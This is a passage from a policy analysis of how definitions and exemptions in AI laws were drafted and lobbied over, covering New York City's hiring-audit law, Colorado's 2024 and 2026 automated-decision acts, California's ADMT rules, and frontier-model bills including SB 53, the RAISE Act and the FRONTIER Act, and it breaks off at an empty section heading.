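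The hospital group NYU Langone asked for a health care exemption in a comment included in NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, but the final definitions don't contain one. The group had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in a year, or about 29 for each job, and objected to giving candidates ten business days' notice before using software on them. The notice requirement may be less of a burden than the group feared, because the rule accepts a notice on the employer's website, which could stay there permanently.

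Another commenter, Mike Fetzer, wanted "statistical modelling" and "data analytics" removed to keep the law focused on AI. Only the City Council could have done that, because the words are in the statute. A third commenter argued that hiring without software is worse, since a person who glances at a CV for ten seconds leaves no record of why they rejected it. This objection is serious because a company that returns to unaided human judgment avoids the audit, and its hiring may become more biased.

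Workday, the human resources association SHRM and the law firm Gibson Dunn also filed comments. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers led by Groves analysed the comments and concluded that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool. They also linked lobbying to the law's lack of attention to disability, pregnancy and age. Their analysis is weaker evidence than a redline because it doesn't match each request to a phrase in the rule.

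### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

The law took effect in July 2023. That autumn, for *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell students looked for audits and notices as a job applicant might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed. The sample came mostly from companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs.

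Among 391 employers, the study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 that had jobs open in the city, it found 14 audit reports (about 5%) and 12 notices (about 4%). The notice figure is probably too low, because employers may send notices by email or post and the students did not submit applications.

The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting these figures. Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why an audit might be missing. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may have decided its tool falls outside the definition, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have paid for an audit and kept it private. It may also have complied where the students couldn't see it, by sending the notice directly to applicants or posting documents somewhere obscure.

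Nobody knows how many of the 267 employers the law covered, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate. Fourteen audits would mean 70% compliance if the law covered 20 of the employers, but 7% if it covered 200.

The researchers also had Consumer Reports email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. This is the most direct evidence that companies rely on the definition, though companies that could give this answer may have been more willing to reply. One of the others said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The law had changed what that company did, but an outsider looking for an audit on its website would have found none, just as with a company breaking the law.

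Other employers seemed unsure of the test. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Several posted statements that they didn't rely solely on automated tools, but that isn't enough to exempt them, because the law also covers tools that carry the most weight in a decision.

A later, more thorough search found more audits, but still few. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year and had found 116 audits, in 44 reports, by November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, had one. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software. That is a loose upper limit on the share that use software to score or rank people, since applicant tracking software doesn't always do so.

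The published results look suspiciously good. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it, possibly on their lawyers' advice. The city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, but a published audit with bad results could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination suit that costs far more.

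### The comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of New York City's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The auditors found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints, and the auditors tested that system by calling the city's 311 helpline. Three quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

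The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. This may be the clearest evidence in the record that companies disregarded the law. A company that publishes an audit has usually accepted that the law covers it, so the definition can't explain its mistakes, though some may have been honest.

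The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But a job seeker can complain about a hidden tool only if she knows about it, and she would normally learn of it from the notice that the employer failed to give. One would therefore expect few complaints whether most employers obeyed the law or ignored it. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for offenders before anyone complained, or to fully investigate the violations the auditors had found.

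Sources disagree about how much the department could have done. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the comptroller concluded that the law does allow this but the department rarely did it.

### Exemption, disregard or weak enforcement

Low compliance under these laws has three possible causes, which call for different remedies. If most employers fall outside the definition, doubling the city's inspectors would uncover few violations, and the Council would need to rewrite the definition. If covered employers are ignoring the law, they would ignore a new definition too. The third cause, weak enforcement, encourages employers to ignore the law or read its exemptions generously, because they run little risk of a penalty.

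An outsider usually can't separate the causes because the deciding fact is inside the company.

| What an outsider finds | Lawful explanation | Unlawful explanation | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta offers no manual for its headset | It supplies repair materials to nobody | It supplies them to its own repairers | Its repair arrangements |
| Sony refuses a camera manual | It first made the model before July 2023 | The act covers the camera | The date of first production, and a ruling on the wording |
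| An employer posts no hiring audit | It uses no tool, or gives the score too little weight | It uses a covered tool and has published nothing | Its software and how it makes hiring decisions |

Outsiders could check more if employers had to file a short statement listing the tools they use and why they consider them exempt. The city does not keep a public register even of completed audits, and Gerchick and colleagues found that some employers replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address.

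New York City may soon test the enforcement explanation. Samuel Levine, who became the department's commissioner in early 2026, co-signed the 2022 Federal Trade Commission letter supporting New York's repair bill. His strategy for AI stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The mayor has given the department more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, which could show how much weight an employer gave a score if the employer kept a record of it.

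## Automated-decision laws in Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed it once and replaced it before it took effect, so nobody can test what companies did under it in the way the Cornell students did for New York City's hiring law. But three versions of its definitions can be compared: the 2024 act, the changes that trade groups proposed that December, and the 2026 act on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The trade groups got only some of the exemptions they wanted. Some of the changes that narrowed the law most weren't in their proposals, and the civil rights and labour groups in the negotiations agreed to them.

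### The 2024 act and its delay

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated "high-risk" AI systems. A system was high-risk if it made, or was "a substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision such as who gets a job or a loan. Companies that built these systems (developers) or used them (deployers) had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year, warn people before a decision, explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal.

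Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations in May 2024 and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the act's sponsor, dropped his own attempt to fix it in 2025 because few of the people he had consulted backed it. Two rival bills failed in a special session that August, largely over who should be liable for discrimination caused by software, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). Legislators instead postponed the start date from February to June 30, 2026.

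### What the trade groups asked for

*Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), by the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, is a 17-page table that pairs each proposed change with a reason. The copy on the legislature's website has lost its redline marks, so proposed deletions look the same as words the groups wanted to keep. Additions are easy to find because they don't appear in the 2024 act, but readers have to infer the deletions from small clues. For example, the groups put an extra "or" before "insurance" in the list of covered decisions, which suggests they wanted to remove the last item, legal services.

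The groups asked to narrow most of the main definitions. Employment decisions would cover only hiring, promotion, termination and pay, and housing decisions would cover only a primary residence. The groups also wanted an entity-level exemption for every creditor subject to the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It would have exempted a lender's hiring software as well as its lending software, much as the financial exemption in Illinois's biometric law exempted universities' exam software.

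The table describes most of these edits as clarifications, but one of them would have removed a duty from some companies. The 2024 act defined a developer as anyone who develops an AI system, and the groups wanted to limit the term to people who develop high-risk systems. Nearly all of a developer's duties concerned high-risk systems, but the act also required developers and deployers to tell people when they were talking to an AI system, whatever its risk. Under the narrower definition, the maker of an ordinary customer service chatbot would have been neither a developer nor a deployer, so it would not have had to tell people this.

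BSA, the software trade association, had produced its own redline two days earlier (BSA, 2024). The redline seems to have limited high-risk systems to those intended to make a consequential decision, so a company that used a general tool to choose among job applicants could have argued that the law didn't cover it.

### The work group

Polis convened a new group in October 2025. It met in private, and its business members often disagreed with those from civil rights and labour groups, according to The Sum & Substance. In March 2026 the group unanimously endorsed a replacement. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, one of the three groups behind the 2024 proposals, helped negotiate the text through its president, Loren Furman, who was a member.

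The definitions in the AI Policy Working Group's *Proposed Bill* (2026) are nearly identical to those in the bill that Rodriguez then introduced. Legislators appear to have left those definitions unchanged until the governor signed the bill on May 14, so people in private meetings settled almost all of the law's scope. Nobody has published an equivalent of TechNet's New York redline for those meetings. Comparing the final text with the 2024 proposals shows which requests succeeded, but not who argued for them in the meetings or what they gave up in return.

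The bill had support from advocacy groups as well as industry. At the Senate committee hearing on May 5, 12 witnesses supported it, ten asked for changes, one was neutral and none opposed it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association. The witnesses who wanted changes included Furman's chamber, Consumer Reports and a communications workers' union.

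### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Under the 2024 act, software was a substantial factor if its output assisted in making a decision and was "capable of altering" the outcome. Under the 2026 act's "materially influence" test, the output must be more than trivial and must actually affect the outcome.

Suppose a lender's software gives an applicant a low score, but the loan officer would have refused the loan anyway because the applicant earns too little. The 2024 act would have covered the score, since it could have changed the result. Under the 2026 act, the lender can argue that the score did not affect the decision. This argument might fail, because the act lists "scoring" and "ranking" among the ways an output affects an outcome, and a court could decide that scoring the applicant is enough. ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison,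 calls the new test "somewhat narrower" than the old one, which seems about right.

The difference probably matters more after a decision than before it. A deployer must give notice before it uses the software, when it can't yet know whether the output will affect the decision. A prominent public notice is enough, so most companies will presumably post one for everybody. But the deployer owes a rejected applicant an explanation and a human review only if the software influenced the decision, and the company holds the evidence of whether it did.

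It is unclear whether industry asked for this change. The trade groups' table reprints the definition of "substantial factor" without adding any words and marks it "pending further review". BSA's idea of an intended purpose reappeared in the 2026 act, but only for developers. A developer must supply documentation only for uses for which the software was marketed, configured, contracted or sold.

### Excluded technologies

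Colorado's 2024 act listed 18 technologies, including calculators, databases and video games, that were not high-risk unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. The act defined high-risk systems by the same test, so the list exempted nothing that the definition would otherwise have covered.

The 2026 act drops the condition from its list of 14 technologies, and only spreadsheets have a condition of their own. This turned a list of clarifications into a list of true exceptions, a distinction Judge Chang drew in the Illinois case against Google.

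The list seems to come from California. The work group's draft names the same 14 technologies in the same order as the California privacy agency's rules, which Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) quotes in a note. California exempts them only "provided that they do not replace human decisionmaking". The work group's draft omits that proviso and adds the narrower condition on spreadsheets.

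This exemption may reduce coverage less than it appears to. If a vendor called its scoring product a database, a court could find that the score is something the software made from a database and not itself a database, just as Chang held that a face template is not a photograph. Under the 2024 act, though, a vendor would have gained nothing by calling its product a database.

The trade groups wanted to add three items to the 2024 list, the last of which was "other internal business operations tools". Their additions would have exempted nothing if the limiting condition stayed. If they meant to delete it, the last item would have created a very broad exemption, because hiring is arguably an internal business operation. Readers cannot tell which they wanted without the redline marks.

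The 2024 act did contain two true exemptions, with no such condition, for systems "intended to" perform a narrow procedural task or to detect patterns in past decisions. The trade groups asked for two more:

- **Tools that improve finished human work.** This exemption was in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024) but not in the later Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024). The groups were asking for something that legislators had already removed.
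- **Tools that perform a "preparatory task" for an assessment.** This could have exempted most hiring software, since its makers usually say that it prepares the ground for a human decision.

All four exemptions resemble exemptions in the European Union's AI Act, which does not allow them for any system that profiles people. The trade groups' version had no such limit. The 2026 act includes neither of the two exemptions the trade groups asked for.

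### Summaries and chatbots

The 2026 act deals with preparatory work through two overlapping exemptions for summaries. One excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate or present information "for human review of administrative processing". The last phrase may be a slip for "human review or administrative processing". If it isn't, it is unclear whether reading job applications counts. The other excludes the use of software to summarise information for human review, as long as it doesn't also produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that influences the decision.

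The second clause is well drafted because its limiting condition depends on what the software does. The first has no condition about scores, so a vendor might claim that ranking applications is a way of "organising" them. That argument would be weak because the act lists rankings as a typical output of the technology it regulates.

The exemption for chatbots changed more. The 2024 act required a chatbot's use policy to prohibit discriminatory or harmful content. The 2026 act's conditions cover marketing and use in consequential decisions, which is closer to the law's purpose, but they depend mostly on documents that companies write themselves. The act requires a policy but doesn't require anyone to enforce it.

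Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for one job and could use any of three tools. The first ranks the applicants, and a recruiter interviews the top 20. The second only summarises each application. The third is a general chatbot, and the recruiter asks it whom to interview.

| Tool | 2024 act | 2024 act with the trade groups' changes | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks the applicants | Covered | Arguably exempt as a preparatory task | Covered |
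| Only summarises applications | Probably covered | Arguably exempt as a preparatory task | Exempt, unless it adds a score or inference that influences who gets an interview |
| General chatbot asked whom to interview | Covered | Probably covered | Unclear |

The ranking tool is easy to classify, since 480 people lose their chance because the software ranked them too low. ZwillGen's lawyers consider software that filters out candidates "almost certainly in scope" of the new act. The 2024 act probably covered the summaries too, because it counted any "content" about a person used as a basis for the decision, though a vendor might have called summarising a narrow procedural task.

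A summary can still determine who gets an interview. If the software leaves out an applicant's best job, the recruiter may never learn of it, and under the 2026 act the applicant has no right to know that software was used. The argument for exempting summaries is that office software now summarises almost everything, and applicants learn very little from a notice that appears on every job advertisement.

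The chatbot is the hardest case. It loses the exemption if it was "intended by a person to be used in a consequential decision". The recruiter intended that use, so if she counts as the "person", the employer owes the rejected applicants an explanation. The employer would reply that the clause refers to whoever supplied or set up the chatbot, and that company policy forbade what the recruiter did. If the employer is right, applicants lose their rights when an employee breaks the rules. ZwillGen expects most general chatbots to fall outside the act if companies configure and govern them properly. On either reading, the chatbot's maker would have no duties unless it marketed or configured the product for hiring.

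### Fraud prevention and facial recognition

The 2024 act did not restrict a company's ability to prevent fraud "by any means other than the use of facial recognition technology". The trade groups' table has two commas in a row after that phrase, so the groups probably wanted to delete it.

The 2026 act includes the exemption the groups seem to have wanted. Activities relating to fraud prevention technology don't count as consequential decisions, and the exemption has no condition about facial recognition. A separate exemption, for complying with economic sanctions, allows companies to use facial recognition only to confirm someone's identity.

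The work group's March text put fraud prevention and sanctions in one long item, and the limit on facial recognition applied to both. The bill introduced in the Colorado General Assembly split that item into three and kept the limit only for sanctions. This could be a late concession or an accident of redrafting, and the published texts don't show which.

Suppose an online lender compares each applicant's selfie with pictures of suspected fraudsters and rejects anyone who matches. A wrongly matched applicant could have demanded an explanation and an appeal under the 2024 act. Under the 2026 act, the lender can argue that the law doesn't cover this step. The applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law if the software works worse for people of her race.

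### The requests compared with the result

| Request in December 2024 | 2026 act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit education decisions to admission and enrolment | Still covers any "education opportunity" | Not adopted |
| Limit employment decisions to hiring, promotion, termination and pay | Covers access to, selection for and pay in jobs, but only between employers and employees | Partly adopted |
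| Limit housing to a primary residence | Covers leasing or buying any home in Colorado | Partly adopted |
| Remove legal services (inferred) | Removed | Adopted |
| Count only builders of high-risk systems as developers | Counts only builders of covered ADMT and of components meant for it | Adopted |
| Exempt tools that improve finished human work | No such exemption | Not adopted |
| Exempt preparatory tasks | Exempts summarising, with conditions | Partly adopted |
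| Drop the facial recognition limit on fraud prevention (inferred) | No limit | Adopted |
| Have chatbot policies ban "unlawful" instead of "discriminatory" content | Policies must ban use in consequential decisions | Not adopted |
| Exempt security, infrastructure and internal business tools | Exempts cybersecurity, system reliability and routine processes that don't influence a decision | Partly adopted |
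| Exempt creditors and housing-finance bodies, and extend the bank exemption to banks' suppliers | No such exemptions, though creditors can avoid sending duplicate notices | Not adopted |
| Exempt AI used only for scientific research | Exempts developers that use ADMT only for research and not for real decisions | Partly adopted |

The final text fully meets three of the groups' 12 requests, partly meets five and does not meet four. The requests did not necessarily cause these changes, because the work group's other members may have wanted some of them for their own reasons.

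Companies gained more from changes to the duties than from any of these exemptions. The 2026 act removes the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the annual impact assessments, whereas the trade groups' 2024 proposals would only have trimmed them. The groups got less than they wanted on appeals. They had proposed replacing a rejected person's right to appeal with a chance to report concerns to the attorney general, but the act gives the person a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

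### Where the 2026 act covers more

The law firm Davis Polk (2026) writes that the changes to the law's scope "cut in both directions", and some definitions became broader. A consequential decision now only has to "relate to" someone's access to a job, loan or other covered service, while the old definition required a material legal or similarly significant effect. The 2024 act covered only AI systems that infer how to generate their output, but the 2026 act covers any software that processes personal data to help decide something about a person. A landlord's program that adds up points for income and rental history would now count, even if it uses no AI. The act also protects residents of other states who apply for jobs or other opportunities in Colorado.

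Legislators removed several of the 2024 act's exemptions for federally regulated firms. A bank no longer counts as compliant because its regulator examines its AI under equivalent rules, and systems developed by housing-finance entities and much work for federal agencies are no longer exempt. Insurers are still exempt in their insurance business, but no longer when they hire. The 2024 act also required a company that relied on one of its regulatory exemptions to prove that it qualified, and the new act doesn't.

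The health-care exemption, by contrast, became broader. The 2024 act exempted a hospital or health insurer only for AI recommendations that were not high-risk and needed a health-care provider to act on them. The 2026 act exempts these organisations from nearly everything except its rules on employment decisions, some notices to patients and disclosures about financial help with bills. It still lists "health-care services" among the decisions it covers, but the main exemption covers most of the organisations that make them. The remaining coverage applies to companies outside the federal health privacy law, such as some wellness apps, and to providers that treat Coloradans from another state. The drafting is more careful than Virginia's, because a hospital's supplier is exempt only for services it provides to the hospital. Storing one hospital's files doesn't exempt a cloud company's other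 work.

### Federal pressure and the default

Colorado's legislators had other reasons to act besides the trade groups' requests. A December 2025 executive order criticised state laws on algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 act in federal court, and the Justice Department joined the suit in April 2026. According to Arnold & Porter, the lawsuit led to a stay of enforcement only because the replacement bill seemed likely to supersede the act. The work group had already agreed its definitions in March, so the Justice Department's intervention can't explain them. The executive order and Polis's dislike of the 2024 act may well have influenced them.

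The repair and biometric cases suggested that exemptions are hardest to win when a strong law will stand if legislators do nothing. In early 2026, Colorado's 2024 act was due to take effect on June 30 unless legislators changed it. That deadline would have given consumer and labour groups some bargaining power, which may be why the new act keeps a right to human review and drops the exemption for banks. But federal hostility and the lawsuit made the old act a much less secure fallback than Colorado's repair law had been. Each side won something, which fits this explanation reasonably well, though a single private negotiation can't confirm it.

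In a policy statement on AI accuracy proposed in July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission said the narrowed version of the law "poses many of the same concerns" as the original and that federal law may override it. The Commission's main objection, according to Arnold & Porter, is that the liability provisions could push developers to alter their models' outputs, a concern that changing the list of exempt technologies would not address.

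### The attorney general's rules

How much the act covers now depends partly on what counts as "non-de minimis", the act's term for more than trivial. The attorney general's draft rules of August 11, 2026 offered a low and a high threshold for public comment, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. A revised draft of October 6 contains a presumption about when software materially influences a decision. Presumptions usually shift the burden of proof, so if the final rules keep this one, a lender that says its score made no difference may have to show that, and much of the gap between the 2024 and 2026 tests would close.

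Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that several provisions go beyond the statute. The letter asked the attorney general to narrow the presumption and to allow at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of any duties under them. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw points out that this statement doesn't bind anyone later. Technology and banking groups raised similar concerns at the October 26 hearing stage, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules.

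In New York City, an agency used its rules to narrow a law that the council had written broadly. Colorado's attorney general could do the reverse, but Phil Weiser will soon leave that office because of term limits, and his successor will decide how strictly to enforce the rules. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the work in 2026–27, assuming it needs 0.4 of an extra employee. Companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before they face a case.

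The act provides for better evidence than New York City has produced. Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies it has given time to fix a violation. But these figures won't show how many companies decided that the law didn't apply to them.

### California's rules

California narrowed its definition through agency rulemaking. The state's privacy agency wrote its rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) under the state's general privacy law. Its 2024 proposal covered software that replaced a human decision or "substantially facilitated" one, meaning that the person treated the software's output as a key factor. The final rules, adopted in 2025, dropped the second category and cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

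A business therefore avoids California's rules if a person who understands the software's output considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. ZwillGen notes that Colorado's act has no equivalent exclusion. An employer whose staff judge every application independently might still argue that the software had no material influence.

There is a decent argument for California's approach. It rewards companies for keeping people in charge, and a law on automated decisions has less reason to regulate decisions that people really make. But people tend to defer to a score they have been given, and an outsider can't easily distinguish a real review from a quick glance. Spending five minutes on each of 500 applications takes about 42 hours, while spending ten seconds on each takes less than an hour and a half, so an employer that wants to avoid the rules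 has an incentive to glance at each application and call it a review.

For the three hiring tools, the final California rules depend on what the recruiter does:

- If she interviews the top 20 in a ranking and never opens the other 480 applications, the software has replaced her judgment for those 480 people, and the rules should apply.
- If she reads all 500 applications with the ranking beside her, the rules probably don't apply, though they would have under the 2024 proposal if the ranking was a key factor.
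- If the software only summarises applications and she makes her own choice, she is probably outside the rules.
- If she invites whomever the chatbot suggests without checking, she is probably inside them, whatever the chatbot's marketing says.

California handles the chatbot better than Colorado because its test depends on how the recruiter made the decision, not on how a company described the product. Its list of excluded technologies has the same advantage.

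California's rules also apply to fewer companies because they cover only businesses subject to the state's privacy law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two states' thresholds as "vastly different". A 30-person company with $5 million in revenue that neither buys nor sells personal data is outside California's law. Colorado's act has no minimum size, so the same company would have duties there if it used software to rank job applicants. Where California's rules do apply, they are stronger in one important respect, because people can generally opt out of the automated decision, while in Colorado they can only ask for a human review after the decision has gone against them.

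## Frontier AI laws and the bills before Congress

Whether Colorado's and California's automated-decision rules apply depends mainly on how a company uses the software. Laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, can't easily rely on that test. The harms they address, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack that no person directed, could arise from almost any use. Legislators have instead based coverage on how a developer made the model and how large the developer is.

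Most of these laws use a compute threshold, which is an amount of computation used in training, usually 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion additions and multiplications. A developer can estimate this before training starts, so it knows whether the law will apply, and it can't avoid the law by describing the product differently. A cost threshold uses the dollar cost of the computation instead. A revenue threshold is based on whether the company can afford to comply, regardless of the model. None of the three measures danger. Computation is a rough guide to a model's ability, but revenue is almost no guide to it.

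### California's two bills

Senator Scott Wiener's first frontier AI bill in California, Senate Bill 1047, began in 2024 with a broad definition. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. The performance clause would have still covered equally capable models as training methods improved, but a developer would have had to predict benchmark scores to know whether the bill applied.

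By that summer Wiener had dropped the performance clause and added a condition that the computing used to train a model also cost more than $100 million at market prices. Startups and investors had complained that the bill would catch small firms, and Wiener cited the $100 million figure in reply. In August he added a $10 million floor for companies that fine-tune, or further train, someone else's covered model.

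The best-known corporate request, a July 2024 letter from the AI company Anthropic, was mostly about enforcement. Anthropic wanted the state to sue only after a harm had occurred, and it opposed a new agency. Wiener accepted several of its proposals. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed the bill and argued for federal rules.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote in his veto message. The cost condition had reassured small firms, but it also made the bill easier to criticize on this point.

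State legislators then turned from liability towards transparency, according to Carnegie Endowment's (2025) comparison of bills from California, New York and Michigan. Wiener's next bill, Senate Bill 53, required the largest developers to publish their safety plans. Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits a working group that Newsom had convened. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

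Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train, whatever the training cost. The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good answers. Every frontier model developer has some duties, including reporting serious safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates earns more than $500 million a year, must publish a full safety framework.

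Late amendments added the revenue threshold, and it is unclear who asked for it. The working group had been sceptical of thresholds based on a developer's size. In July 2025, Anthropic had suggested lower thresholds, such as $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. When it endorsed the bill, it called the 10^26 figure an "acceptable starting point" and warned that some powerful models might not be covered. So at least one company covered by the bill wanted a broader definition than the one legislators adopted.

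In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI proposed that companies meeting federal or European standards should count as complying with the state's, an approach closer to the exemptions in privacy law. The final act allows this only for incident reports, and only if a state agency finds the federal rules equivalent.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with the sponsors on a rewrite, which the legislature enacted as a chapter amendment in 2026. The same process had narrowed the repair law three years earlier. The rewrite was based on California's text.

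| | As passed, June 2025 | After the chapter amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing; or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Foundation model over 10^26 operations |
| Developer with the fullest duties | Has spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Has annual revenue over $500 million |
| Release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
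| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The rewrite seems to have dropped the clause on distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that it learns similar abilities. California's text has no such clause. The rewrite also widened the law slightly by removing the cost condition on models. As in Colorado, companies probably gained more from the changes to duties and penalties than from the changes to definitions.

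There is less public evidence of industry's role in this bill than in the repair law. The AI Alliance, a group whose members include Meta and IBM, told lawmakers in June 2025 that the bill was "unworkable", but it was objecting to the whole bill. Nobody seems to have published a company's proposed edits to the definitions. Hochul also had her own reason to copy California, since companies could then follow one set of rules in both states.

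### Three test cases

Small differences between these definitions decide real cases. Suppose computing costs $110 million per 10^26 operations.

The first model uses 7 × 10^25 operations in initial training and 4 × 10^25 in later reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. It reaches the 10^26 threshold, and is therefore covered, only if the later training counts.

Another developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then uses its outputs to train a small one with 10^25, a tenth of the threshold. The small model costs $11 million and can do most of what the large one does.

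The last case is a young company that also trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It has spent $2 billion on AI in three years, nearly all of it from investors, and earned $2 million, $13 million and $30 million in those years.

| Text | 7 + 4 model | Small distilled model | Low-revenue company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 1047, as vetoed | Unclear | Not covered | Covered |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Unclear | Covered if its developer has also spent over $100 million on frontier models | Covered |
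| Senate Bill 53 | Covered | Not covered | Lighter duties only |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Covered | Not covered | Lighter duties only |

The two older texts don't make clear whether they cover the first model, because their 10^26 tests referred to training without mentioning later stages. Both texts also set a minimum cost. If the price of computing halved, the 7 + 4 model would cost about $60 million, and neither text would cover it even with every stage counted. The effective threshold would have risen to about 1.8 × 10^26 without a vote.

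New York's distillation clause was also weaker than it looks, because only developers that had spent $100 million would have had duties. The clause would have covered the small model if the company that built the large one had made it, but not if a different company had copied the large model's abilities for $11 million.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), an earlier federal bill, avoided the first problem by referring to the "total quantity" of computing. To be covered, a model also had to be either broadly capable or designed for outputs about biology, chemistry, nuclear matters or cyber capabilities. It had to be accessible to users in the United States as well, so a developer that kept its model in-house would have had no duties under the bill.

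### The FRONTIER Act's definitions

Congress has not enacted a frontier AI law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

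The FRONTIER Act has the longest drafting history. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft that would have overridden state AI laws. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan released a revised version in November without Obernolte. The clauses below come from the July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the revision may have changed some of them.

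The July text defines a frontier model almost exactly as California does, later training included. It then sorts developers into three tiers:

- **Frontier developer:** has trained, or started to train, a frontier model.
- **Large frontier developer:** over the past 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- **Very large frontier developer:** over the same period, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

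Developers in each tier have all the duties of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Large developers must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to check that they follow it. An independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department judges whether the framework is good enough, but only for very large developers.

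The thresholds had changed considerably since June. The June draft required a company to have $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, whereas the state laws apply a revenue threshold only to large developers. The June threshold for large developers was $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to a CQ Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax. The July threshold of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth as much.

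This widened coverage substantially. Under the June draft, the low-revenue company in the example would have had no federal duties. If the draft had also overridden California's law for such companies, it would have had no state duties either. A narrow definition is most harmful in a law that overrides broader ones. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws.

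### Openings in the July text

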